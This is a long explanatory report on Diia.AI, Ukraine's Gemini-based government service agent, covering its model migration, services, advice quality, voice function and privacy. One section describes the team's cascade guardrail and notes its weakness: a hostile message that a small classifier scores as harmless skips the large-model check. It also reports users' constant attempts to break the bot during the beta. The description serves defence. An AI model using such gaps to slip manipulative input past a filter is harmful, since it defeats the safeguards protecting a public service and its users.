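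Gemini 2.0 Flash was due to retire from Vertex AI on 1 June 2026, 18 days after Diia.AI reached the app, according to Google Cloud's lists of model versions from early and late May. Google blocks new access to a model a month before it retires, but existing customers can keep using it until the retirement date. After that, software that calls the model typically gets an error.

Unless Google made a private exception, Diia.AI must have moved to another model by 1 June. The ministry probably switched before the app launch, since opening the agent to a much larger audience on a model with less than three weeks left would have been odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash, available since June 2025, would have been the obvious choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May, too late for the launch.

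A new model may interpret the same message differently, and Google advises customers to test all their critical functions when they switch. Because the ministry depends on an outside supplier, Google decided when the ministry had to replace the central component of a public service. The ministry's AI centre has acknowledged long-term questions about the cost, capacity and sovereignty of a model that runs outside government, according to Apolitical.

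What else the ministry had to redo depends on what it meant by "fine-tuned". Strictly, fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on example questions and good answers, to change its internal numerical values. Fedorov wrote that Gemini had been fine-tuned on "Ukraine's internal digital infrastructure", including services from Diia and its business and education sites. He presumably meant texts about those services, since a model can't be trained on infrastructure itself. In a LIGA.net interview that Kitsoft summarises, Iefremov also said that the ministry's side had handled the fine-tuning.

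Ovcharenko's abstract for the Fwdays talk mentions a different method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and sends them to the model with the question. If someone asks how to sell a car through Diia, Gemini would get the current instructions and could base its answer on them. According to the abstract, the team used RAG to fight misinformation. This makes sense because staff can correct an outdated instruction by editing one document, without changing the model.

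The team may have used both methods, but people often say "trained" or "fine-tuned" when they mean that a model has access to certain documents. The same Kitsoft summary uses "trained" in a similar way when it describes a plan to let administrators choose what an assistant will know by managing "the data on which the AI is trained". RAG is the better-supported explanation because the technical director gave it and named a specific technique. If the team did fine-tune Gemini 2.0 Flash in the strict sense, it would have had to repeat the training on the new model, but it could have reused a document collection.

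### The guardrail

Masking keeps users' data from leaving Diia. A separate filter, called a guardrail, checks every message to Diia.AI and blocks harmful or manipulative ones. A state service is an attractive target because a screenshot of its agent producing an insult or a false statement about the war would carry the government's name.

Volodymyr Holomb, an engineer at the state enterprise DIIA, gave a Fwdays conference talk, *Defence-in-Depth*, on how the team built its own guardrail. According to the talk's abstract, ready-made filters proved much less reliable in use than in laboratory tests. The abstract does not give the reasons, but language was probably one of them, since Apolitical reports that the team developed its protections specifically for Ukrainian. The war may have been another. A filter that treats every mention of explosions or death as harmful would block people the agent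 is supposed to help, such as those whose homes had been shelled.

The team also considered having a large language model judge every message. It could consider context, but each check would cost money and make users wait longer. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ovcharenko expected in October 2025 that the portal's load would reach 300,000 requests a month, twice the original estimate. At that rate, the judge would have added 300,000 model calls a month.

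Holomb's team chose a cascade instead. Small, fast classifiers (programs trained to sort messages into categories) check every message first and handle most of them. A large model examines only the messages that need a closer look. If the classifiers settled nine out of ten messages, for example, the 300,000 extra calls would fall to 30,000. The abstract does not give the actual share.

In a typical cascade, a classifier scores each message. The system lets through clearly harmless messages, blocks clearly hostile ones and sends doubtful ones to the large model to check. Developers have to choose which scores count as doubtful. Too wide a range pushes costs back up, while too narrow a range leaves more of the classifier's mistakes unchecked. The main weakness is that a hostile message that looks harmless to the classifier gets through without a check by the large model.

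The agent can start only approved services, which adds another barrier beyond the guardrail. A message that gets past the guardrail should therefore do little worse than produce an embarrassing reply or an unwanted income certificate.

### Hostile requests during the beta

Users tried to "break" the assistant on the day it was released, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's summary of an interview Ovcharenko gave to the Ukrainian technology site DOU. In May 2026, Bornyakov said that a "very large part" of the requests on the portal had been hostile and that "people just sat and attacked us". The attempts to break the bot's logic were constant, so the team had to install an additional guardrail. The attempts had died down somewhat by the time the app launched.

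dev.ua puts total requests at more than 6 million, a disputed figure, and writes that attacks made up the "lion's share". That goes further than Bornyakov's own words, which don't necessarily mean a majority. He also called the messages "phishing", which normally means tricking people into giving away information, so he seems to have been using security terms loosely. Some of what he counted as attacks may have been curious people asking the bot for things it was never meant to do.

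The login requirement supports that reading. Unless they had stolen an account, people attacking the agent did so under their own names, which serious attackers would have good reason to avoid. But Holomb stresses in the abstract that the agent operates during an information war, and a few skilled attackers could matter more than thousands of bored users. Bornyakov did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

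## Residence extracts and traffic fines in the app, May 2026

The ministry added Diia.AI to the mobile app on 14 May 2026, the day of its Mintsyfra Summit, as Levytskyi (2026) notes in *Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо*, an interview with deputy minister Koval. In the app, the agent could issue residence extracts for adults and children and send drivers their traffic fines with a payment link. To use it, people updated the app, tapped the Diia.AI icon in the middle of the bottom panel and described what they needed, according to ministry instructions reported six days after the launch in Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*.

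Like the portal version, the mobile agent opened as a beta, though it handled real documents and fines. The Ministry of Digital Transformation described it as still learning and asked people to try the three services and send it other requests.

British and Swiss aid again supported the work, the British through UK DIGIT, a digitalisation project that the Eurasia Foundation runs, and the Swiss through EGAP. When the ministry and EGAP announced the launch, they gave no amounts and did not name Kitsoft, which had connected the agent to services on the portal. It is therefore unclear who connected it to services in the app, or whether the app's chat starts services through the same layer on Liquio.

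### Why the portal came first

The team had to prepare for the app's much larger audience. The portal's chat was already heading for 300,000 requests a month instead of the planned 150,000. Ovcharenko said the load would be enormous if even 25% of users turned to the assistant, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

If a quarter of the 22 million users, or 5.5 million people, each sent one request a month, the agent would get about 18 times the traffic expected on the portal. That averages about two requests a second, which a large online service can handle. But requests do not arrive evenly, and each needs at least one call to a language model. A request for a document also needs a query to a registry that another public body runs.

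The choice of services added to the load. Ukrainians ordered more than a million residence extracts a month in 2025, about ten times the number of income certificates. If all those orders had moved to the chat, they alone would have generated over three times the monthly traffic that Ovcharenko expected on the portal.

Koval told Levytskyi that 100,000 people used the agent in its first 24 hours in the app, and almost 2 million in about two weeks. If each first-day user sent three messages, the app received as many in a day as the portal was expected to get in a month. Two million is about 9% of the 22 million app users Ovcharenko had counted, which is well short of 25%, but the agent reached it in only two weeks.

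The team also had eight months on the portal to see how people would attack the agent before it opened to the app's larger audience. In May 2025 Fedorov had announced a wait of six months, but the chat took twelve to reach the app, where it was added as a button beside the menus.

### An adult's residence extract, step by step

The user types something like "I need a residency certificate". Gemini has to match this to the residence extract, as it does for the income certificate on the portal. The app then asks whom the document is for, since the request could mean the user or their child. The order then goes to the State Migration Service's information system, which looks up the person's entry. The extract appears in the chat, where the user can download it. The user can also follow the order's status there, according to Komersant Ukrainian.

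At no point does the user have to type an address, because that comes from the register.

The State Migration Service said that people who ordered the extract from the app's menu could download it as a PDF "within 24 hours". This probably means the file stayed available for a day, because the agency said in the same notice that processing takes a few minutes. If the chat uses the same service, users would be wise to save the file when it arrives.

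#### What the extract contains and who asks for it

The extract gives the person's name, registered address and registration date. If they are no longer registered at that address, it gives the address and the date of removal. It can also show that an authority has cancelled an earlier entry.

Under Ukrainian law, an extract confirms what the register held at the date and time when the system produced it, according to Finance.ua's *Чи приймуть роздруківку з «Дії» для підтвердження місця проживання* (2026). The same article explains that offices have to accept a printout if it has the QR code, because paper and electronic extracts have equal legal force. By the legal definition, an extract may also confirm that the register holds no address for a person. The Migration Service, however, describes the app as producing an extract only if it finds information about the person, so someone who needs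 proof of having no registered address might leave the chat without a document.

When the extract first reached the app's menus, people needed one for a quarter of state services, according to Profpressa's *Витяг про місце проживання можна отримати в застосунку "Дія"*. Its examples include jobs, bank accounts, marriage and kindergarten enrolment. The article also notes that state bodies can check all the information in the registers themselves. A quick way to order the extract is useful when a bank or private employer needs one, but it would be better if nobody had to order one for a state kindergarten. Ordering through chat doesn't remove that requirement.

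The word "residence" could also lead the agent to the wrong document. People displaced within Ukraine prove their status with a different document, a certificate that they are on the register of internally displaced persons. Someone from Kharkiv who now lives in Lviv might write, "I need proof of where I live". The residence extract might show the old Kharkiv address, while the office in Lviv might require the displacement certificate. In a menu, the user picks one of the two by name. In the chat, Gemini has to detect that the request is ambiguous and prompt the user to clarify. The ministry has not published any tests of how often it does this.

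#### Seconds or minutes

The official sources disagree about how long the extract takes:

| Source | Document | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital Transformation, at the launch | Adult's extract in the chat | "in minutes" |
| Ministry of Digital Transformation, at the launch | Child's extract in the chat | "instantly" |
| EGAP | Adult's extract in the chat | "in a matter of minutes" |
| Komersant Ukrainian, on the ministry's instructions | Either extract in the chat | "within seconds" |
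| State Migration Service | Extract from the app's menu | "a few minutes" |

None of these is a measurement, such as an average over a month of orders. "Minutes" is the safer claim. The chat changes how a person places the order, but it cannot speed up the Migration Service's system, which still has to find the entry and produce the document. The instructions that give the time as seconds also describe tracking the order in the chat, which would be pointless if every extract arrived at once. Some extracts probably do arrive within seconds, when the register responds quickly.

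#### When the register is offline

Outages later in 2026 showed that Diia's residence services depend on the Migration Service. Maintenance on the agency's systems made four of them unavailable until 8 a.m. on Monday 24 August (UNN, *В "Дії" до понедельника будут недоступны четыре услуги*, 2026). Three residence services were down from 20 to 24 September. Going to an administrative service centre in person would not have helped either, according to Karminova (*«Дія» призупинила три послуги до 24 вересня 2026*, 2026).

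The extract was probably among these services, in which case the chat could not have delivered one on those days. A menu can show that a service is unavailable before anyone orders it, but an agent has to get the outage status from the system behind it and tell the user. Otherwise it may accept the order and leave the user waiting days for the document.

### Extracts for children

According to Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*, a parent starts with the same kind of message and then ticks one child or all of them. This takes less typing than the portal's form, which required the series and number of the child's birth certificate.

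Diia must already have the children's names for the parent to tick them. The ministry did not explain in its announcement where the names come from. The most likely source is the state's birth records, which name the parents and contain the certificate details that the portal asked people to copy out. If so, a grandparent or guardian who is raising a child might not find the child on the list, and neither might a parent whose child's birth was registered abroad.

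Suppose a mother, Iryna, has a nine-year-old son, Marko, and a four-year-old daughter, Sofiia, who is about to start kindergarten. Iryna writes, "I need a residence extract for my daughter." The app lists the people she can order for, and she ticks Sofiia. The Migration Service's system finds Sofiia's entry, and the extract appears in the chat. If Marko needs an extract for school too, Iryna can tick both children in a single order. She would presumably get two documents, since the school needs only Marko's address.

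Suppose the family moved last year and Iryna registered Marko at the new address but forgot to register Sofiia. The agent would work correctly and both extracts would arrive without any error, but Sofiia's would show the old address. Iryna would find out only when she or the kindergarten read it.

The tick lets Iryna pick the right child even if Gemini misreads "my daughter" or her message mentions two children. It can also protect the children's privacy, because the app can display the list and record her choice on Diia's side without passing their names through Gemini. The ministry has not confirmed that it works this way, but there would be little reason to build it otherwise.

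### A traffic fine from notice to receipt

When a driver has a new traffic fine, the agent posts a message in the chat without being asked. The message gives the amount, the date and details of the violation. The driver presses a button to pay and gets a receipt in the same chat.

#### Where the fines come from

The information on fines comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs' Register of Administrative Offences. The register receives data from speed and traffic cameras and parking inspections, according to *The Ministry of Internal Affairs' Register of Administrative Offenses has been updated*, an announcement by INFOTECH, the state enterprise that wrote the register's new software. INFOTECH promises that fines will appear in Diia faster but gives no times.

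Drivers with an electronic licence or vehicle registration certificate do not need to set anything up, according to INFOTECH's *Parking fines are now available in the Diia and the Driver's Dashboard*. Diia retrieves the fines from the register automatically. It needs a link of this kind between a person and a car because cameras photograph number plates.

The register does not show every driver all of their fines. UNN's *Parking fines are now available online in Diia* reports that digital services at first showed only fines from cameras and patrol officers, so drivers did not always learn of a parking inspector's decision. When the interior ministry added parking fines, it started with seven cities: Lviv, Zhytomyr, Khmelnytskyi, Dnipro, Vinnytsia, Drohobych and Bila Tserkva. Kyiv was not included, so a driver there could have had an unpaid parking fine that did not appear in the chat. The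 digital ministry refers only to "traffic fines" and does not list which kinds the agent announces.

#### What was new about the notice

Diia users could already see and pay traffic fines in the app before the agent launched. The app had added photos and videos of violations caught by cameras, and it accepted cards, Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to UNN's *Diya adds photos and videos of road violations to auto-fixation fines*. The interior ministry's own app and Telegram bot also already notified drivers of new camera fines, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine's *The possibility of paying fines has been renewed on the official resources*.

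The agent puts the notice, the payment and the receipt in one conversation. The digital ministry presents the notice as proof that the agent is proactive, meaning that it acts before anyone asks. Drivers do receive the notice without asking, but sending it doesn't require a language model, because ordinary software can check a register and send a message when a new entry appears. Gemini becomes useful if the driver replies to ask what the violation means or how long they have to pay.

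Descriptions of the chat notice mention the amount, date and details but no photo or video. If the notice includes neither, a driver who doubts the fine would have to open the older part of the app to see the evidence before paying.

#### Paying within ten days

Drivers who pay a camera fine within ten days get a 50% discount, so a UAH 340 fine would cost UAH 170. The discount comes from Article 300-1 of the Code of Ukraine on Administrative Offences and does not apply to fines that patrol officers issue, according to OTP Bank.

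An early notice can therefore save money for drivers photographed by a camera, who may not know about the fine until a message arrives and can halve it by acting quickly. Drivers stopped by an officer already know about the fine and get no discount. The launch announcements do not mention the discount, so it is unclear whether the chat shows the reduced amount or the deadline for it.

The receipt in the chat is evidence that the driver has paid. Only the person fined can check whether the authorities have recorded the payment. They can look in Diia or the interior ministry's online driver's account, or ask the police, as a senior patrol police official explains in UNN's *Drivers in Ukraine received clear instructions on how to pay fines*.

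#### Contesting a fine

It is less certain that a driver can challenge a fine in the chat. Komersant Ukrainian quotes the ministry as promising that, if the car is registered to someone else, the driver can "take responsibility or appeal the decision directly in the chat". The launch announcements from the ministry and EGAP mention only the notice and the payment link. Dovhaniuk also mentions the receipt, but not an appeal.

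The sentence is also ambiguous. Read literally, it covers only people driving a car that belongs to someone else. This is a common problem with camera fines, because the camera identifies the car and the owner may have lent it to a relative. Taking responsibility would then mean that the relative accepts the fine in the owner's place. The quotation doesn't make clear whether owners who were driving but think the camera was wrong can also appeal.

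Appealing a fine by the ordinary routes takes more effort than pressing a button. According to Hudushchan's (2026) guide to appeals, *Як оскаржити штраф за порушення ПДР*, a driver has ten days from receiving the decision to contest it. A complaint to the head of the police unit is free, and the police have ten days to consider it, but they rarely overturn their own fines. Going to an administrative court is more promising. The driver does not have to pay the fine while the case is open, and has another 15 days to pay after losing. Hudushchan took this advice from the website of a law firm, which has an interest in recommending court. Even so, an appeal in the chat would most plausibly be a complaint to the police rather than a court case.

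The ten-day periods for appealing a fine and for paying it at a discount largely overlap, so a driver with a doubtful camera fine has to choose between paying half and appealing. A driver who appeals and loses will probably owe the full amount. Paying in the chat takes one tap. If appealing means leaving Diia and writing to a court, the design will tend to push people towards paying, including some who have a good case. Showing the appeal deadline next to the payment button in the notice would help. Until a second source confirms that the chat accepts appeals, drivers should not rely on it to contest a fine.

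### How the services compare

The four services that people could use through Diia.AI after the launch differ in more than the document or payment they produce:

| Service | Where it runs | Who starts the exchange | What the user supplies or confirms | Where the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income certificate | Diia portal | The user | The period it should cover | The user's account on the portal |
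| Adult's residence extract | Diia app | The user | The person it is for | The chat |
| Child's residence extract | Diia app | The parent | One child or all of them | The chat |
| Traffic fine | Diia app | Diia, when it finds a fine | The payment | A receipt in the chat |

Paying a fine is the only one of the four services in which a mistake can cost the user money, and a payment is harder to undo than an order for an unwanted document. According to the ministry, the driver sees the details before pressing the button to pay, so the agent should not pay anything just because it misread a message. Requiring consent here is sensible, and it will matter more if the ministry adds services that file applications or change registrations.

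The income certificate remained available only on the portal. dev.ua gave it as an example of what the new button in the app could produce, but the ministry described it as a portal service and listed only the three new services for the app. The residence extracts were not added to the portal either. In June 2026, Levytskyi asked Koval when the portal's agent would issue anything besides the income certificate. Koval talked about plans for voice and gave no date for other documents.

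Diia.AI was therefore the name of two agents with different abilities, and users had to know which one to open. The app's agent also gained services slowly. In *Від цифрової до агентивної держави*, a late September 2026 column for the news site 24 Kanal, Kyslyi (2026) still listed its working services as residence extracts, fines, help in finding other services, and credit histories, which were a recent addition.

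## Advice and suggested services in the chat at launch

After the May 2026 launch, Diia.AI could complete four services across the app and the portal. For everything else, it gave advice. When a person described a need, the agent named a suitable service and explained how to get it, and the person then did the rest in Diia's ordinary menus and forms. The agent "will guide you, select the service for your situation" and suggest next steps, according to a Telegram post from Diia quoted in ForkLog's *AI Agent Introduced in Ukraine's Diia App* (2026).

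Advice was probably the agent's main use from the start. Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) that more than 200,000 people had used the agent on the portal by March 2026, but they had ordered only a little over 6,000 income certificates. Even if every certificate went to a different person, about 97% of users had come for something else, such as getting advice, looking at their own records or trying the new chat.

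### How advice differs from an order

Conventional software produces the documents that users order. When a user asks for advice, no service runs and Gemini writes the reply itself, presumably with the retrieval method that Ovcharenko described.

Advice is much easier to extend to new services than ordering by chat. For advice, the team needs accurate instructions for each service, whereas ordering also requires a working connection to the service. This is why the agent could launch with advice on the portal's whole catalogue but only one document to order.

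Advice also gives the model more room for error. The figures on an income certificate never pass through Gemini, but Gemini writes every sentence of advice. If it leaves out a condition or invents a step, the reply will read as smoothly as a correct one.

The agent also covers some matters beyond the portal's services. According to Fedorov, users can ask it for help choosing a grant from Diia.Business, the state's site for entrepreneurs. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reports that the agent explains how companies can join Diia.City, Ukraine's special legal and tax regime for technology firms.

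The assistant is meant to refuse questions on other subjects. When the portal version opened, Diia warned that the assistant would not suggest a name for a cat or a recipe for tom yum soup, as dev.ua's *Say 'Hello' to 'Diia.AI'* reports. Razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* says the agent also won't discuss politics or the war, and warns that it might therefore decline a question about payments to displaced people in occupied areas. The article gives no example of such a refusal. Still, the line is hard to draw because many requests for state help in Ukraine arise from the war.

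### A question about subsidies

A user might ask the chat, "How do I get a subsidy?" In Ukraine this usually means the housing subsidy, which helps households pay for utilities, gas and fuel. The launch announcements do not show a reply to this question. Dovhaniuk comes closest, reporting that the chat takes users through the steps to get social payments. A correct reply would have to describe the service that Diia already offers.

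People have been able to apply for the subsidy on the portal since the end of 2021. In March 2024, the government cut the application time from half an hour to ten minutes, according to UNDP's *Simplified application for a subsidy can now be submitted in 10 minutes* (2024). The form shrank from 21 fields to 7 because registers now supply most of the documents, as Komersant's *In 10 minutes* explains. Komersant says the service is for people who have not yet applied for a subsidy. UNDP, which helped develop the service, says it is also for people whose earlier application has expired.

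The agent should therefore suggest the service called "Subsidy application" and tell the user where to find it. The user still has to:

1. log in to the portal with an electronic signature or BankID
2. choose "Subsidy application" in the Services menu
3. check the personal data in their profile and correct it if necessary
4. enter the address for which they want the subsidy
5. tick the utilities it should cover and complete the remaining fields.

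The portal was still taking subsidy applications in November 2026, when Mazurchuk (2026) published *Як оформити субсидію через Дію у 2026 році*, a guide to the data, documents and bank account number (IBAN) that applicants need. After sending the form, applicants wait for a decision.

The chat saves the user from searching the menu, but the user still has to fill in the same ten-minute form. Someone who asks in the app may also have to switch to the web portal, where UNDP and Komersant both say the form is located.

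The agent cannot guarantee that the household will get the subsidy. Gemini can explain the conditions, but it does not have access to the applicant's records. The login also doesn't show whose name is on the utility bills. The subsidy goes to that family member, so a woman asking on behalf of her elderly mother might start the application from the wrong account. A careful reply would mention this and add that people can apply through the Pension Fund's website and app, by post or in person. According to UNDP, they can do so anywhere in the country, regardless of their registered address.

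### A damaged home

Someone whose home has just been shelled may not know that any aid programme exists. When the portal version opened, Diia said the agent would tell people with damaged homes about eRestore, according to dev.ua. English-language sources also call the programme eRestoration or eRecovery.

The agent then gives the user instructions for uploading photographs and sending the application to the commission that decides on it. At launch the agent could do the matching, but users still had to apply themselves. In May 2025 Fedorov had promised that the agent would send the application itself, but by the time it opened on the portal, he was writing only that it would "guide" users and "explain" the process.

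Matching is useful here because the user's words do not appear in the programme's name, so searching a menu for "shelling" might find nothing. Gemini can match the message to eRestore if it includes the cause of the damage. Fedorov's version of the example mentions only a damaged home, while the OECD's specifies damage from military action. The cause matters because eRestore does not pay for a burst pipe or a kitchen fire. If a user writes only "my home is damaged", the agent should ask what happened before it recommends anything.

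### Opening a sole proprietorship

When a user writes "I want to open a sole proprietorship," the agent responds with step-by-step instructions, according to ForkLog. The user has named the service exactly, so Gemini needs to do little interpretation.

razomua.media wrote in May 2026 that such a user would receive instructions "or immediately a service". The second half is wrong, or at least premature. The article's own list of what the agent could do contains only residence extracts, income certificates and fines. The user still had to register the business through the ordinary service on the portal.

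The difficulty in this case comes after the matching, when the user must make decisions such as which tax group to choose. A user who gets poor advice may not find out until the first tax bill.

### Why identical questions can get different answers

Fedorov warned at the launch that Diia.AI might answer identical questions differently. He said that it adapts to wording and context, but that doesn't explain why two people who type exactly the same words into a new chat might get different answers.

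The main reason is the way language models produce text. A model builds its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, and the software around it usually picks one with some randomness, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose a reply about the subsidy begins "You can apply" and the model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

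| Next word | Probability | Where the sentence might go |
|---|---|---|
| on | 70% | "on the Diia portal" |
| by | 20% | "by post" |
| at | 10% | "at a Pension Fund service centre" |

All three continuations are correct, but they send people to different places. The first choice also influences the rest of the reply, so one user might get instructions for the online form and another might get directions to an office.

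Developers can turn the randomness down until replies hardly vary, but the ministry has not said what setting Diia.AI uses. Even with no randomness, answers could change when staff edit the instructions or when the ministry moves to a new version of Gemini. Earlier messages in the same chat also count as context, so "How do I apply?" means something different after a question about gas bills than after one about grants.

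Fedorov presented the variation in the advice as flexibility and personalisation. Different phrasing is harmless, and a simpler explanation may help someone who writes simply. Differences in substance are harder to defend in a public service, because two people in the same position should hear about the same entitlements. A menu is less helpful, but it shows everyone the same page. "Personalisation" is also an overstatement, because Diia is meant to keep users' names and records from Gemini, which can then tailor its advice only to what they type.

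### Why wording matters

According to Fedorov, the clarity of a request, including its keywords and context, plays a crucial role in the quality of the reply. Three people who all need the housing subsidy might write:

- "How do I apply for a housing subsidy?"
- "I can't afford the gas this winter."
- "I need help with money."

The first message names the service. The second describes the problem well enough for Gemini to identify it. The third could equally be about a pension, aid for displaced people or a business grant, so the agent has to guess, list several services or ask a question. If it guesses, the user may never learn about the subsidy.

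It therefore helps to say what has happened, whom it concerns and what result is needed. The people who most need help finding a service are often the least able to describe it in official terms. A language model handles everyday wording far better than a keyword search does, which is the best argument for using one to search a catalogue this large. An easy test of Diia.AI would be to describe the same need in fifty different ways and count how often it names the right service.

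### How users rate replies

At the launch, Fedorov described ratings of "effective" and "ineffective." The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request* (2026) calls these likes and dislikes, and says users can give one after every reply or leave a comment for the developers.

Users mostly rate a reply on whether it seems clear and answers their question, because they usually cannot tell whether it is correct until they have followed it. Someone directed to the wrong benefit might give a well-written reply a like and be refused the benefit weeks later. Ratings are therefore better at catching confusing or irrelevant replies than convincing mistakes, and razomua.media points out that a mistake by a state assistant can make someone miss a deadline or lose a payment.

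Disliking an answer does not get the user a corrected one. Users who need help with a problem still have to contact Diia's support desk, which dev.ua reported would keep working alongside the agent.

### 150, 165 or 200 services

Sources give three figures for how many services AI in Diia can advise on. The right one for Diia.AI is "more than 150", which both the Ministry of Digital Transformation and Tsvok used in March 2026. It matches the number of services in the portal's catalogue, and Fedorov had said the agent could explain any of them.

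The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* gives the figure of 165 for the support desk's AI consultant, which it lists separately from Diia.AI. That figure includes features of the app and the portal as well as services, according to UNN.

The figure of "more than 200" services appears in a report from the agent's first weeks by the news site Glavnoe, on the ministry's partnership with Google. It may come from adding the app's about 65 services to the portal's 150, which would double-count any service available in both. The ministry's own later figure is lower and more specific.

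The figure of 150 applies to the portal's agent. In its launch post, Diia promised advice on "services in Diia" in the app too, but didn't give a number. The figure counts the services covered and doesn't measure the quality of the advice on each one.

### Three meanings of "proactive"

The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the mobile agent as one that "independently offers services" and works "proactively". In the same announcement, Bornyakov called the app a "proactive assistant" and then explained that "you set tasks in human language", which is how an ordinary assistant works. The ministry and its officials use the word for three different things:

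| What prompts the agent | Example | What it could mean for the housing subsidy | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message from the user | The agent suggests eRestore to someone with a damaged home | A user complains about gas bills, and the agent suggests applying | Available on the portal and in the app |
| An event | A driver gets a notice of a new fine | Diia tells a user that their subsidy has expired | Available in the app, for traffic fines only |
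| Registry data showing that a person may qualify | Diia offers a student a programme for students | Diia offers the subsidy to a household with a low income | Planned |

RBC-Ukraine reports Tsvok's example of an agentic state that anticipates people's needs: a user writes "I've had a baby" and gets the necessary steps and an offer to apply for the state's baby package. The agent offers something the user did not ask for, but this is the weakest form of anticipation because the user has to mention the baby first.

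In October 2025, technical director Ovcharenko described plans for a slightly more ambitious version, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The agent would also tell someone registering as an entrepreneur about grants, and a new university student about international programmes. The student example could belong to any row of the table, depending on whether the agent learns about the enrolment from the student or from a register.

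Fine notices meet a stricter definition, but the register behind them already records who owes what. To offer a subsidy without being asked, Diia would have to combine data about a household's income, members and home, then apply the rules on who qualifies. According to InternetUA, the ministry was still planning its first offer of this kind in August 2026, for the end of the year. Until then, a pensioner who didn't know about the housing subsidy could learn about it from Diia.AI only by opening the chat and mentioning their bills.

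## Voice requests, credit history and offers without a request, June to December 2026

In July 2026 Diia.AI began accepting voice requests on the portal, and in September the agent in the app began fetching credit reports. The ministry also promised offers based on data the state already holds about a person, which would reach people who don't think to ask, such as some pensioners. That service does not appear to have launched by early December.

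### Talking to the portal

The ministry announced the voice function on 15 July 2026. A user opens the portal's home page or an existing chat, presses the sound wave button and asks a question aloud. The agent gives the same answer aloud and in text. Voice mode stays off until the user confirms it in the settings, which are in the user's profile, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026).

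According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, users can do the same things by voice as in the typed chat: get explanations of the portal's services, find information about their sole proprietorship, check their insurance record and order an income certificate. Roman Kyslyi, who succeeded Tsvok as the ministry's chief AI officer, announced the function again on 11 August in RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), when it was already about a month old.

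The voice comes from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in AI speech. The ministry says ElevenLabs provides the speech synthesis, which turns text into spoken words. A voice assistant also needs speech recognition to turn spoken words into text, but the ministry has not named the supplier. Presumably the user's question is converted to text, masked and sent to Gemini like a typed message, and ElevenLabs' software reads out the reply.

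The ministry intends the function for people who find it hard to type or to read from a screen. InternetUA also mentions people with motor impairments, and Kyslyi mentions older people. The function should help most with typing, because users still have to log in, find the button and change a setting on a screen, and the income certificate still arrives as a document that someone has to read. Many blind people already use a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, so the main gain for them is being able to dictate.

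Dictation can also introduce errors. If the recogniser gets the year wrong, Gemini will order a certificate for the wrong year, and a person with poor sight may not spot the error in the text. Most such errors would be caught if the agent repeated the period aloud before placing the order. The ministry does not mention such a step.

### What happens to the recorded speech

The ministry says Diia saves the whole text history of a conversation. It has not said whether anyone keeps the voice recordings, for how long, or whether a supplier may use them to train AI models.

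Masking works on text, so if a user says "I am Olena Kovalenko", the speech recogniser has to process the name before any software can remove it. A recogniser on Diia's own servers would keep the name inside the secure perimeter. An outside company running the recogniser would receive both the name and the voice, which can itself identify a person.

The spoken reply raises the same problem. When a user asks about their insurance record, Diia adds the personal data after Gemini has written its part. The agent reads out the same answer that it displays, so the speech software probably needs that data too. ElevenLabs could therefore receive the record even if the ministry's promise about Gemini is true. Running ElevenLabs' software inside the perimeter or reading aloud only the general part of the answer would prevent this, but the ministry has not described either arrangement. Users can avoid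 the risk by typing instead of speaking.

The app did not yet have voice requests on 26 September, when Kyslyi wrote in the 24 Kanal column that the team would add them "soon". There is no sign that it had done so by early December.

### A credit report in the chat

A credit history records a person's loans and how punctually they repaid them. Banks check it before lending. Since September, app users have been able to write "Get my credit history" and receive a report from the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories (UBKI).

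The agent first checks whether the user can get a free report. It then takes the user's tax number from their verified Diia data, sends the request to the bureau and returns a PDF in the chat, according to Kyslyi. If the connection fails, the agent suggests using the bureau's website, Finance.ua reports. People previously had to register with a credit bureau and wait a day to be verified, according to *Чи не брали на вас кредит* (2026), an article in the legal newspaper Zakon i Biznes. Replacing that wait with the Diia login saves far more time than ordering a residence extract by chat does.

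The agent lets people read their credit history but not change it, although Kyslyi writes that they can now "manage" it. The credit report shows current and past loans and lenders' enquiries, so it can reveal a loan that a fraudster took out in the user's name. In that case the agent explains where to seek help but does not file a complaint, according to Zakon i Biznes.

The other documents that Diia.AI delivers come from state registries, but credit bureaus are private. The finance site Ricardo explains in *Кредитна історія* (2026) that there are several bureaus, and that a person's loans may be on file at one or more of them, depending on which ones the lender works with. A clean report from UBKI therefore doesn't rule out a fraudulent loan, and anyone who suspects one should also check the other bureaus. Ricardo names two, MBKI and the First All-Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories.

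#### One free report a year

The report is free once a year. Each further one will cost UAH 90, but in early November the ministry had not yet enabled payment. Until it does, the agent fetches the free report that the bureau has already generated, if there is one, according to Zakon i Biznes. Someone who asks twice in a year may therefore get the old report again or, as Finance.ua describes, only the date of their next free one.

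The limit makes misunderstandings slightly more serious, because an unwanted credit report uses up the year's free one, whereas an unwanted residence extract does no harm. Once the ministry connects the payment, the agent ought to ask for confirmation before every paid order, as it does with fines.

Exactly a year after the report, the app notifies the user that they can order another one free. The user did not request this reminder, but sending it requires only a stored date and no judgement about what the user is entitled to.

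#### What the bureau and Diia receive

Kyslyi says that information goes to the bureau only when the user directly asks for the report, and that it is sent through authorised channels with encryption and "anonymisation". The request itself can't be anonymous, because the bureau needs the tax number to find the right person. "Anonymisation" may refer to what Gemini receives.

Kyslyi has also said that Diia.AI does not store the bureau's data, according to Zakon i Biznes. Someone has to store at least the date of the report for the reminder to go out, though a date is much less sensitive than a list of loans. But the PDF appears in the chat, and neither Kyslyi nor the ministry has explained how long it stays there.

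### Offers based on what the state knows

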